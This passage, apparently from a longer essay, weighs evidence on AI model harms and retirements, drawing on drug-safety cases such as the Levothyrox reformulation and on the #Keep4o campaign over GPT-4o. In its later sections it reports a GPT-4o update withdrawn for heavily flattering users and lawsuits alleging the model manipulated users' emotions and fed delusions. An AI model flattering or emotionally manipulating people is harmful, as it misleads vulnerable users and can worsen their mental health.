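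Similar events can serve as controls. If the story about Model A mentioned only delusions, the company could check whether reports of panic attacks rose too. A similar rise in both would suggest that the story had made users more willing to report mental health problems in general. The control should be about as alarming as the event being studied. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* notes that people may report striking events such as suicidality more readily than less noticeable ones. Complaints about slow answers would therefore be a poor control for delusions.

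The company can also check reports about other products. If delusion reports also rise for models that the story did not name and that nobody has updated, people are probably responding to the news. If they rise only for Model A, the company still can't tell whether the story prompted the reports or the model got worse.

A comparison of models can also exclude reports prompted by publicity, if they can be identified. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, when 101 were expected. Of these, 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. That combination appeared only six other times among nearly 40 million reports, so the reports probably came from a single court case. After the researchers removed every report with the combination, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, when 97 were expected.

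A campaign that gives chatbot users a template might leave a similar trace. To identify people who write in after a news story, the company has to rely on the question about how they heard of the form. If 50 of the 60 new reporters mention the story, excluding them lowers Model A's ROR from 10.3 to 5.2. Some of the other ten probably saw it too. The company should apply the same exclusion rule to every model and every kind of complaint, since removing only the delusion reports about Model A would bias the comparison in Model A's favour. It should still read the excluded reports.

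When it is unclear which reports to exclude, the company can follow Boissieu and colleagues and make the test as hard as possible for the signal to pass. It would drop all 60 new reports about Model A and discount any of the original 40 with another possible explanation, such as a manic episode that began before the conversations. It would leave the other models' reports unchanged. If 10 of the 40 have another explanation, the ROR is 3.1, with an interval from 2.0 to 4.8. The company would have to discount 24 of the 40 before the lower limit fell below 1.

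A signal that passes this test is hard to dismiss as a product of the news story, but one that fails may still be real, because people who were already manic may be the kind of users the model harms.

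## What two reformulated thyroid drugs show about replacing a product

Publicity is harder to correct for when it follows a real change in the product. In New Zealand in 2007 and in France in 2017, drug companies moved patients to a new version of a thyroid tablet. The active ingredient was the same and trials had found the new version equivalent on average, but more patients than expected reported harm. AI developers do something similar when they replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the product's name.

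Both tablets contained levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone. People whose thyroid gland makes too little of the hormone take it every day, often for decades. The right dose differs from person to person, and the gap between too little and too much is narrow. Doctors check the dose with a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which rises when thyroid hormone is too low and falls when it is too high. Both companies changed only the inactive ingredients, such as lactose and starch, which give a tablet its bulk and hold it together.

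### Eltroxin in New Zealand

GlaxoSmithKline began distributing the new Eltroxin in mid-2007. The levothyroxine came from the same Austrian factory, according to *Eltroxin Formulation Change* by Medsafe, New Zealand's drug regulator. But the tablets looked different and no longer had a line for breaking them in half, so some patients had to change how they took their dose.

About 70,000 people in New Zealand took Eltroxin, the only brand of levothyroxine approved there. According to bpac's *New formulation of Eltroxin*, an article for doctors, the national reporting centre had received 14 reports of problems attributed to levothyroxine before October 2007, the first in 1973. By 4 August 2008 it had received 462 about the new tablets, 419 of them after press coverage began in mid-June. The other 43 arrived in the eight months before the coverage, about three times as many as in the previous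 34 years, so reporting had already risen before publicity greatly increased it.

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared adverse event reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories. After the first story, the median number of adverse events reported per day rose from 0 to 13.5. After the second, it rose from 6 to 18.5, and only reports of the symptoms the story mentioned increased significantly. After the third, it rose from 12 to 15.5, not a significant change, although reports of one of the two symptoms in that story did increase.

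We would expect this pattern whether the stories made people ill or led them to connect a symptom they already had with their tablets, and counts of reports cannot separate the two. The study also had no sham dates to show how much reports would have risen without the stories.

The reporting centre's director read the first 294 reports and found that patients generally did not use stock words or phrases from the media, which counts against simple copying. In Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, he writes that some went to great lengths to describe their symptoms, and that the accounts resembled the news only after his staff had coded them into standard medical terms. He concluded that "a real issue is apparent".

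Original wording in reports is good evidence that people were not filling in a template, but much weaker evidence about whether the nocebo effect caused their symptoms. A headache caused by expecting harm hurts as much as any other, and the person who has it will describe it in their own words.

The director also had 44 reports of patients who improved after they stopped the new tablets or changed to another product, and in 15 the symptoms came back when they restarted. The recurrences were mostly allergic and stomach symptoms. These patients knew which tablets they were taking, so expectation could have affected what they felt, though it is a poor explanation for a swollen face. Other patients had symptoms of too little hormone that went away when they raised their dose, often by tiny amounts, which suggests that they absorbed less from the new tablets. The director could not explain the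 headaches and eye pain.

Medsafe's *Media Conference Information* notes that Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, which had introduced the same tablets, had not seen an increase in reports. That makes a widespread fault in the tablets less likely, but it does not rule out harm to a small group whose complaints went unreported elsewhere.

### Levothyrox in France

Merck released its new version of Levothyrox on 27 March 2017. The French drug agency, ANSM, had asked for a tablet whose strength would be more stable on the shelf, and Merck replaced the lactose with mannitol and citric acid. About 2.2 million people switched between March and June. They had no alternative, because Levothyrox was then the only levothyroxine product available in France.

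Wémeau, Lehnert and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Safety Profiles of the New and Old Formulations of Levothyroxine*, counted reports over two periods of about 15 months:

| | Old formula, March 2015 to June 2016 | New formula, March 2017 to June 2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 295 | 42,775 | 145-fold |
| Medically confirmed reports | 149 | 5,503 | 37-fold |

The share of reports confirmed by a professional fell from about half to 13%, so most of the extra reports were unconfirmed. The number of confirmed reports still rose far too much to dismiss.

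Wémeau and colleagues found that the most common confirmed events made up similar shares of the reports on both formulas, and concluded that the balance of benefit and risk had not changed. The similar shares only weakly support that conclusion. If the new tablets gave some patients the wrong dose, those patients would report the same problems as people on the wrong dose of the old tablets. There would be more reports, but the shares could stay similar.

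ANSM's *Enquête officielle (3ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018) covers 31,411 reports that reached the regional reporting centres in the first 13 months, equal to about 1.4% of the people who took the new formula. The investigators thought under-reporting was much lower than usual. The last batch held 14,101 reports, 92% of them from patients, and showed exactly the same pattern as the earlier batches. The investigators concluded that even a very large number of reports could no longer help them explain what was happening.

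EPI-PHARE's *Impact of Levothyrox formulation change on health and healthcare use in France* (2019) used health insurance records to compare 1,037,553 people who started the new formula in spring 2017 with the same number of similar people who had taken the old one in 2016. It followed each group to the end of that group's year, for 7.5 months on average.

The risk of hospitalisation was 5% lower in the 2017 group, and the risk of death was about the same. Sick leave of a week or more was 2% more common, but it rose by a similar amount among people on diabetes tablets, who served as a control. Visits to doctors rose from 6.08 to 6.20 per person, or about 125,000 extra visits in all. ANSM's *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019), a summary of the results, adds that TSH tests rose by 31%, partly because the authorities had recommended them for some patients, and that use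 of tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines increased.

This is good evidence that the new formula did not cause serious harm on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it did not seriously harm a small group. The new tablets are unlikely to have kept people out of hospital, so the 5% fall probably reflects some other difference between the two years. If the new formula had doubled the risk of a hospital stay for 1% of patients, the overall risk would have risen by only about 1%, and a 5% difference between the years would have hidden that rise. Exhaustion and hair loss, which many patients reported, seldom put anyone in hospital anyway.

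### Did the news make people ill?

Some French professors attributed the symptoms to the nocebo effect. Rivière (2018), in *New LEVOTHYROX FORMULA*, disagreed. Most people filed their reports in September 2017 or later, after intense media coverage had begun, but the symptoms they described had most often started in June or July, too early for that coverage to have caused them.

The weak point in this argument is that patients supplied the dates from memory, mostly after the publicity, and knowing when their tablets had changed may have influenced what they remembered. An unfamiliar box or a pharmacist's remark could also lead patients to expect problems, even without television coverage.

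Insurance records, which do not depend on memory, instead suggest that the publicity is the more likely explanation for the extra visits to doctors. According to ANSM's summary, these visits fell mainly between August and October, regardless of when patients had started the new formula. If the tablets made people ill within weeks, those who switched in April should have gone to the doctor earlier than those who switched in June. But people often put up with tiredness until they hear that it might have a cause, so they could have felt ill in June and made an appointment in September.

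Many of the New Zealand patients did not suspect their tablets at first, because they had been stable on them for years. Some suspected them only after extensive medical tests. The nocebo effect depends on expecting harm, so it does not explain these cases well. Coincidence might explain them, because among two million people, thousands will start to feel exhausted in any given summer, and some will later blame whatever changed that spring.

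Blood tests should help to separate these explanations, because worry about a tablet is unlikely to make TSH abnormal, as a wrong dose can. According to Rivière, TSH was normal in 67% of the 1,745 French reports with adequate tests, high in 23% and low in 10%. The third of patients with abnormal results may have had a real dosing problem, and the French investigators accepted that the switch had upset the thyroid balance of a limited number of patients. But some people on levothyroxine have abnormal results at any time, so the switch may not explain all the abnormal results. The symptoms were much the same whether TSH was high, low or normal, which nobody could explain.

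None of these studies gave patients the old and new tablets without telling them which was which. That would have tested the nocebo effect directly.

The reports most likely had several causes. A minority of patients probably absorbed a different amount of hormone from the new tablets or reacted to an ingredient, and publicity then prompted many more reports, some about real but unrelated illnesses and some about symptoms caused by worry. The evidence does not show how many reports each cause produced.

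The British experience shows that it can be wrong to dismiss patients' complaints. MHRA's *Levothyroxine Drug Products* (2013) describes a review that Britain's regulator began after patients and health professionals complained of differences between makes and batches of levothyroxine. The regulator suspended one product because it was not equivalent to others. MHRA's *Suspension of the Teva marketing authorisation for Levothyroxine 100 microgram tablets* traces the likely cause to changes in the grade or source of the tablets' components.

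### How equal averages can hide unequal patients

Before a company replaces one tablet with another, it normally runs a bioequivalence trial. Healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. The new version passes if the ratio of the two averages, including its margin of error, lies within set limits, usually 0.80 to 1.25.

The Eltroxin trial had 36 volunteers. After the researchers subtracted the hormone the volunteers' own bodies had made, the average amount absorbed was about 5% lower with the new tablets, which was within the limits. The average peak level fell outside the limits because its margin of error ran from 0.77 to 0.89. Medsafe accepted the result because levothyroxine stays in the body for days, so the total matters more than the peak. The trial compared the new tablets with a version then on sale in Europe,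 which New Zealand had approved in 1981, and apparently not with the tablets patients were about to give up.

The Levothyrox trial was larger, with 204 volunteers, and the new formula met its stricter limits of 0.90 to 1.11. *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* (Concordet, Gandia and colleagues, 2019) then used the published data to calculate a separate ratio for each volunteer.

| Hormone in the blood after the new tablet, divided by the amount after the old | Volunteers, body's own hormone subtracted | Volunteers, body's own hormone included |
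|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.9 to 1.11 | 67 | 170 |
| 1.11 to 1.25 | 26 | 15 |
| Above 1.25 | 39 | 0 |

Only 67 of the 204 volunteers (33%) were within the limits when the body's own hormone was subtracted, as the European rules require. The average still looked acceptable because the 72 volunteers below the limits and the 65 above roughly cancelled out. When the body's own hormone was included, 83% were within the limits. Concordet and colleagues suggest that a healthy thyroid makes less hormone when a tablet supplies more, which smooths out the differences. Many patients have little or no working thyroid to do this.

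The 33% does not show that two-thirds of people respond differently to the two formulas, because each volunteer took each version only once. A woman might absorb 85 units of hormone from a tablet one day and 115 from an identical tablet a month later. Her ratio would be 1.35, although the tablet had not changed. To show that she responds differently to the new formula, researchers would have to give her each version at least twice and check whether the gap between versions was larger than the gap between repeats of the same version.

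The paper drew at least five letters to the journal. In *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* (Concordet, Gandia and colleagues, 2019), the team answered that it had questioned whether equal averages prove that a patient can safely switch, and had never claimed to explain the patients' symptoms. Its *Authors’ Reply to Lechat et al* (2019) repeated that a switch might be unsafe either because absorption varies more from day to day with the new formula or because some people consistently absorb more from one formula than from the other. The original paper had already conceded that the trial was not designed to show which of these applied.

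The reanalysis therefore showed that the official test had not answered the patients' question, which was whether someone who was stable on the old tablets would stay stable on the new ones. The test compared averages and was not designed to answer that. The reanalysis did not prove that the new formula was unsuitable for anyone.

People who start on one levothyroxine product and stay on it seem to do about equally well whichever product it is. *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels*, an American study of people with mild thyroid problems, found similar rates of normal TSH among those who consistently took a generic and those who consistently took a brand. Their doctors could adjust the dose to the product they were taking. When a product is replaced, the people at risk are those whose dose was adjusted to the old one.

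### What patients were told

GlaxoSmithKline wrote to New Zealand's health professionals twice in June 2007. Medsafe also required the company to label the packs "New Formulation" and supply a leaflet comparing the old and new tablets. The company first addressed the public directly through newspaper advertisements on 18 June 2008, about a year after it began distributing the new tablets and days after the press coverage started.

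In France, users took Merck to court over how it had told them about the change. Judges in Lyon at first cleared the company, but in 2020 an appeal court ordered it to pay 1,000 euros to each of more than 3,300 users. France's highest court upheld the order in March 2022, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. The judgment, Cour de cassation (2022), identifies the fault as a failure to tell users about the change in clearly legible words on the box and in the leaflet. The money was for distress, and the patients did not have to prove that the new formula had injured them.

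Other cases have continued. In November 2024 the same court overturned a decision that had rejected 45 patients' claims for physical as well as moral harm, and sent the case to another appeal court, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Nouveau rebond judiciaire dans l'affaire Levothyrox* (2024). Merck's French subsidiary and ANSM also came under formal criminal investigation for deception. ANSM, which had asked for the change to make the tablets more reliable, acknowledges in a statement on Levothyrox updated in May 2025 that some patients had difficulties with the switch, but firmly denies deceiving anyone.

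Both countries eventually gave patients a choice. New Zealand approved two more brands in October 2008. In France, other levothyroxine products became available from October 2017, and by the end of that year 18% of the people who had started the new formula in the spring had switched to one. Reports began to fall sharply that October, and the French investigators thought the alternatives might be the reason, although the first wave of publicity may also have been fading. France also began importing the old formula under the name Euthyrox. A patients' association estimated in 2024 that about 100,000 people still used it, and Coucke-Haddad (2025) reports in *Lévothyrox* that it will remain available until the end of 2028.

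A patient who moves to an alternative brand is changing products again. Medsafe's *Eltroxin update* (2009) reminded doctors that the brands were not interchangeable and that patients who changed brand would need a thyroid test and perhaps a new dose.

### Replacing a model

An AI developer runs something like a bioequivalence trial when it gives the old and new models the same test questions and compares their average scores. The scores below are invented.

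| Main use | Share of users | Old model's score | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 60% | 70 | 74 |
| Asking for advice | 30% | 70 | 68 |
| Writing fiction | 10% | 70 | 52 |
| Average over all users | 100% | 70 | 70 |

If the chatbot has a million users, 100,000 fiction writers have good reason to complain, and the company can truthfully reply that the average score has not changed. It would have seen the problem if it had broken the scores down by use before the release. Even the fiction score is an average, so some writers may have lost more than 18 points while others lost nothing. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, so the company should run each question several times on both models. Otherwise it will mistake ordinary variation for a difference between versions, an error that is also easy to make with the single doses in the Levothyrox trial.

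A model change needs to be checked separately for existing users and new ones. Someone who has spent a year refining instructions for the old model is like a patient whose dose was adjusted to the old tablet. The new model may work as well as the old one for a new user but still fail with those instructions. Some existing users will fix the problem by rewriting their instructions, much as some New Zealand patients fixed theirs by adjusting the dose. Their complaints will then stop, but that won't mean they imagined the problem.

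Telling users about a model change and letting them choose between versions makes sense even if nobody has shown that the new model is harmful. If a company says nothing, users have to discover the change for themselves, and some will reasonably wonder what else it has not told them. The Lyon ruling applied to a medicine and does not bind AI developers, but an unannounced change to a chatbot can also distress users. However, people who know that a model has changed may start to notice faults that were always there, and the thyroid cases do not show whether good notice leads to fewer complaints or more. With notice, users at least know the correct date of the change and have a reason to save examples of the old model's answers while they can.

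But the comparison fails on the most important point. Regulators had good reason to doubt that the new tablets were toxic, because the active ingredient was identical and the other ingredients were already common in medicines. A developer that replaces a model usually has no such reason to doubt that the new model is at fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users got a different model with different weights. A different model can have new faults, so the developer should be slower than a drug regulator to attribute complaints to expectation. The closest equivalent to a reformulated tablet is a company moving the same weights to new hardware or redesigning the app.

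## Weighing organised campaigns to save or remove a product

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, many users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. They collected testimonies, ran a survey, signed petitions and addressed their findings to state officials. An organised campaign like this is a coordinated effort to gather and submit testimonies in support of a demand. Campaigners choose whom to ask and how to ask them, so a developer can't treat the results like reports the same people sent in separately. But campaigners tend to be the people who used the product most, and they may have noticed things the developer never measured.

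### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogged about the release, noted that users got no transition period. Many protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who had lost a working routine and others who felt bereaved, including a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

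The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* explained that free users could not use the older models.

In late September, users found that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI called this rerouting a safety measure.

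On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had harmed people.

The campaign continued after OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a vigil of about thirty people outside OpenAI's offices on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and a second petition, which asks OpenAI to publish the model's weights for research, had 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights or at least promise not to delete them. According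 to 量子位, the company has not responded.

Outside programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API). On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the two main remaining versions on 14 January 2027. On the same page, OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it doesn't explain the shorter notice there.

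### Who posted under the hashtag

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the public English posts on X that carried the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts and checked them against ten overlapping categories. Most posts fitted none of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's way of working, and about 6% did both.

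The posts came from only 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted once, while one posted 79 times. The ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. So the 27% is a share of posts, and the share of people who felt attached may be much higher or lower. The study also leaves out everyone who lost GPT-4o and did not post about it.

Lai then used lists of key phrases to test whether posts about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention rights, such as consent and having a say. Rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Mentions of grief and friendship showed no clear link with loss of choice.

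Most of the pattern comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also used the language of rights. Of the 41 posts that described the loss of choice in milder terms, 14.6% used the language of rights, which is no higher than usual. Lai treats the jump as suggestive, but the evidence may be weaker than that, because the confidence intervals count every post as a separate observation and a few angry people could have written most of the 16.

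Campaigners have claimed much more for the study. In a press release, the #keep4o Community (2026) says the study "establishes" a neurological bereavement comparable to losing a person, and that users whose choice is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai took no neurological measurements. Every post in the study carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't show what makes someone join.

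The study suggests that users objected to the way OpenAI removed the model, apart from any complaint that GPT-5 was worse. Altman acknowledged this when he called the sudden removal a mistake. But giving some notice did not satisfy people either, since signatures on the main petition passed 20,000 after the January announcement.

### The testimonies and the survey

A volunteer has built the 4o Resonance Library, an online collection of first-person accounts. It held more than 1,070 accounts in February 2026 and more than 1,300 by May, according to a case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI. People write that GPT-4o helped them finish a doctorate, start a business or sleep.

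One person in the press release had irritable bowel syndrome for five years and says the symptoms vanished after two weeks with GPT-4o. The account may be honest, but bowel symptoms often improve without an effective treatment. *Pharmacological Therapies and Their Clinical Targets in Irritable Bowel Syndrome With Diarrhea* lists seven trials of one drug in which between 26% and 44% of patients taking a placebo reported relief. A library of success stories will include people like these whether or not the chatbot contributed to their recovery.

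The case file also lists "medication reduced or eliminated" among the benefits. That could mean that someone got better and their doctor lowered the dose, or that they stopped taking a medicine they needed because a chatbot encouraged them. A safety reviewer would want to investigate the second case as a possible adverse event, so someone has to read these accounts before counting them as benefits.

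In *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) analysed answers that 645 people gave over ten days in December 2025. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Both researchers belong to the campaign and rely on GPT-4o themselves, as they say at the start. They published their questions and code and asked readers to check them for bias.

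Of the respondents with a disability or health condition who had used GPT-4o, 65% called it a significant or essential aid. On a ten-point scale of wellbeing and functioning, current users with a condition reported being about 4 points better off during stable access to GPT-4o than before they first used it. Current users without a condition reported a gain of about 3 points.

Duchesne and Xu recruited through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. People who liked GPT-4o well enough but moved happily to GPT-5 were unlikely to see the invitation. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge this and warn against applying their results to ordinary users.

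The choice of respondents also affects one of the campaign's favourite figures. Among current GPT-4o users with a condition who had looked for a replacement, 94.5% said they had not found an adequate one. But people who find a good replacement tend to stop being current users, so the figure tends to leave them out. Among former users who had relied on GPT-4o mainly for accessibility, 34% gave a better alternative as a reason for leaving.

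Respondents gave all their wellbeing scores from memory, during a dispute about the model. For the months after 7 August 2025, current users with a condition reported a fall of 4.1 points, which erased their entire earlier gain, even though paying users had GPT-4o back within days. Those without a condition reported a gain of 3.0 points and then a fall of 3.8, which would leave them worse off than before they used the model. The rerouting may have been that distressing, or people who were angry in December may have remembered the earlier months as better, and the later ones as worse, than they were.

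The survey has no comparison group of similar people who never used GPT-4o. Many people start confiding in a chatbot during a bad period, and bad periods often end. Respondents without a condition can't serve as the comparison, because they used GPT-4o too.

### Why the antidepressant comparison fails

The press release and the case file both repeat the survey's claim that GPT-4o's effect is comparable to that of antidepressants. The claim rests on R², the share of the differences between people that a calculation accounts for. In the survey, how much people relied on GPT-4o as an aid accounted for 8.4% of the differences in how much they had improved. Duchesne and Xu compare this with 2% to 3% for antidepressants.

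The antidepressant figure comes from trials that compared people on the drug with people on a placebo. The survey's R² shows only that those who said they relied on GPT-4o more also said they had improved more. If GPT-4o had added exactly 4 points to everybody's score, R² would be the same as if it had added nothing, so R² can't measure how much good the model did.

The campaign also quotes a higher figure, 12.1%. It comes from a calculation that included hours of use, age, gender and whether people lived in the United States, so not all of it relates to GPT-4o as an aid.

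The survey found 236 people with a disability or health condition who said that GPT-4o was a significant or essential aid. That is enough to take seriously the claim that such people exist, even without a representative sample. The survey also gives some idea of what they valued. Of 78 autistic respondents, 87% said that they could communicate with GPT-4o naturally, without "translating" themselves. A developer could test whether autistic users can do the same with a replacement.

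### The users an average can hide

The campaign's best argument is that disabled users may lose the most when a company removes a model, and their losses may not show up in its average, just as the fiction writers' losses didn't in the earlier example.

The survey offers some evidence for this. Among current users with a condition, 55% said that rerouting had deprived them of necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35% of those without one. Both groups answered the same invitations, so this comparison is better than the raw percentages. But some of the invitations advertised an "accessibility impacts survey", which would appeal most to disabled people who had had bad experiences. The case file also says that the results constitute disparate impact under American disability law. A survey of volunteers from a campaign can't establish that, but it is a good reason for someone else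 to investigate.

*The AI Quagmire* (2026), from the American Foundation for the Blind, surveyed 1,070 American AI users with disabilities and 665 without. A developer could commission a similar survey about a particular model before announcing its retirement, then question the same people again afterwards. This would be better than asking people to remember how they felt two years ago.

### Who could choose GPT-4o?

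OpenAI's 0.1% figure needs the same scrutiny. The company did not say whether it was a share of all users or only of those who could select GPT-4o, which excluded free users. In its press release, the campaign complains that OpenAI based the percentage on about 800 million users, most of them ineligible, to make the paying ones look insignificant.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published four weeks after the retirement announcement, allows a rough check. It reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users.

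| If the 0.1% is a share of | People choosing GPT-4o each day | As a share of the 59 million paying users |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.5% |
| The 59 million paying users | 59,000 | 0.1% |

The figure in the first row is probably too high, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. The campaigners are still right that the denominator matters, because it can change the estimated number of people affected about fifteenfold. OpenAI is also right that few people chose GPT-4o. A 1.5% share means that about 65 of every 66 paying users chose something else or made no choice.

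A daily figure also misses occasional users. If the typical GPT-4o user opened it two days a week, the weekly number of users would be three and a half times the daily number. According to the *Save GPT-4o* petition, ChatGPT had also been switching people to other models for months. OpenAI did not say how it counted someone who selected GPT-4o but got an answer from another model.

Even with these corrections, the 0.1% would not measure how much people need the model. OpenAI can use it to estimate how many people it will inconvenience by retiring the model, but not how badly. The company could have resolved most of the uncertainty about how many by publishing the share of people with access to GPT-4o who had chosen it at least once in the previous month.

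### Organised testimony of harm

People who say that GPT-4o harmed them have organised too. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November lawyers filed seven cases together, alleging that the model had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathers accounts from people whose chatbot conversations turned delusional, and from their relatives. On 1 June 2026 Florida also sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). That accusation is nearly the opposite of the #Keep4o complaint.

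These accounts have many of the weaknesses of the 4o Resonance Library. A support group for people with chatbot delusions hears from people who already blame a chatbot. Lawyers take cases they think they can win and write complaints to persuade a court. Neither the seven lawsuits nor the 1,300 testimonies can show how often GPT-4o harmed or helped people.

Some accounts of harm are easier to check than accounts of benefit. A death or hospital admission leaves a dated record, whereas someone scoring their wellbeing from two years ago has to rely on memory. In a lawsuit, the court can order the company to produce the transcripts, and the company can challenge what the family says, but the claims remain allegations until the court has tested them. These advantages come from records and cross-examination, so an account of benefit that came with medical records would deserve the same credit.

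A reviewer can't work out GPT-4o's net effect by subtracting seven lawsuits from 1,300 testimonies, because nobody knows what fraction of the people it helped or harmed came forward, and those who died can't give their own accounts. The lawsuits and testimonies could also both be true, since the same warmth might have steadied one user and encouraged another's delusion.

In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one critic argues that the campaign is itself evidence against GPT-4o, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This argument deserves some weight. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users so heavily, and, as with the Claude ratings described earlier, users may approve of conversations that could harm them. Gratitude is therefore poor evidence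 that a model is safe. But treating gratitude as evidence of harm would also count against a model that really did help people. To tell a helpful model from a harmful one, someone would have to find out how users' lives went, for instance whether they kept their jobs and friends.

### What patients changed in three earlier cases

Patients have campaigned both to save medical products and to remove them. The nearest drug parallel to #Keep4o is alosetron (Lotronex), a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome and the drug in the seven placebo comparisons above. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and the manufacturer withdrew it that November. By then, according to the FDA, there had been at least 49 cases of ischemic colitis, in which the bowel loses its blood supply, and 21 of serious complications of constipation. Some of these cases were fatal.

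Patients who had found relief wrote letters, telephoned and testified. *Bowel drug to go back on market* recounts that the company then resumed talks with the FDA. In June 2002 the agency let the drug return, but only for women whose severe disease had not responded to other treatments, and doctors had to enrol in a special programme to prescribe it. BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) reports that this was the first time the FDA had let a product return after a safety withdrawal. An FDA official told reporters that the decision was based on strong demand from patients.

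The patients did not have to prove that alosetron worked, because it had beaten the placebo by between 8 and 32 percentage points in the same seven trials. Trials also confirmed the danger. *Efficacy and safety of 5-hydroxytryptamine 3 receptor antagonists in irritable bowel syndrome* counts nine cases of ischemic colitis among patients who took alosetron in trials and none in the control groups. But the trials could not show how much risk a woman who could barely leave the house would accept for a fair chance of relief. That is a question about values, so the patients were the right people to ask.

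The compromise came from the FDA, which had offered the company restricted distribution in 2000 as an alternative to withdrawal. The patients' campaign seems to have helped bring the company back to it. The FDA dropped the special restrictions in 2023, after studies suggested the drug was safer than it first appeared, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*.

The #Keep4o case file proposes a paid "Legacy Tier" with a daily limit on use, which looks similar to the alosetron programme. But that programme selected patients by medical need and made doctors responsible for the choice, whereas the tier would select people by their willingness to pay. Those most at risk from the model might be the first to sign up.

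The campaign to keep Avastin approved for breast cancer failed. The FDA had given the drug early approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by more than five months. Later trials found shorter delays, and none showed that women lived longer on the drug. When the agency moved to withdraw the approval, the manufacturer, Genentech, appealed. At a hearing in June 2011, women and their relatives testified that Avastin was keeping them alive. The advisory panel voted unanimously against the drug, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the breast cancer approval that November.

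The women may have been right that Avastin helped them, but a woman who is doing well on a drug can't know how she would have done without it. Women who died soon after starting Avastin could not testify at the hearing, while the trials had counted both them and the women who did well. One part of the testimony did fit the evidence, that some patients might respond far better than average, and Hamburg encouraged Genentech to look for such a group. Avastin also stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

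Essure was a permanent contraceptive, a pair of metal coils that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes. Patients campaigned to have it taken off the market. In 2011, women who blamed the coils for pain and bleeding set up a Facebook group, which grew to tens of thousands of members and urged them to report to the FDA. The campaign prompted some of the thousands of reports that followed, but the FDA still investigated them, without treating them as proof. It held a public meeting in 2015. The following year it required its strongest type of warning and ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to run a study comparing women who had Essure with women who had conventional sterilisation surgery. Bayer stopped selling the device in the United States at the end of 2018, citing poor sales. Interim results from the study later showed more chronic pelvic pain and abnormal bleeding in the Essure group.

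In the alosetron and Avastin cases, the regulator already had trials to weigh against the testimony, and in the Essure case it ordered a study. GPT-4o's users had no such evidence, but this was hardly their fault, since only OpenAI could have run a proper comparison before it withdrew the model.

### Handling a campaign's evidence

A developer that receives a case file like the one from #Keep4o, or a bundle of complaints from a law firm, could work through it as follows.

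1. Count people as well as posts. The case file's headline figure is more than a million posts, which is an estimate. The campaign analysed 61,846 of them. If a few enthusiasts write as much as they did in Lai's sample, even a very large number of posts may come from a modest number of people.
2. Remove duplicates across collections. The same woman may have signed the petition, answered the survey, sent a story to the library and posted 40 times. Adding up 23,930 signatures, 645 responses and 1,300 testimonies would count her at least three times. If two accounts share a template but come from different people, both should stay in the count.
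3. Record how each account was solicited, including where the invitation appeared, what it said and what the organisers planned to do with the answers. "Tell us how GPT-4o helped you" and "Tell us what happened when you used GPT-4o" will bring in different stories.
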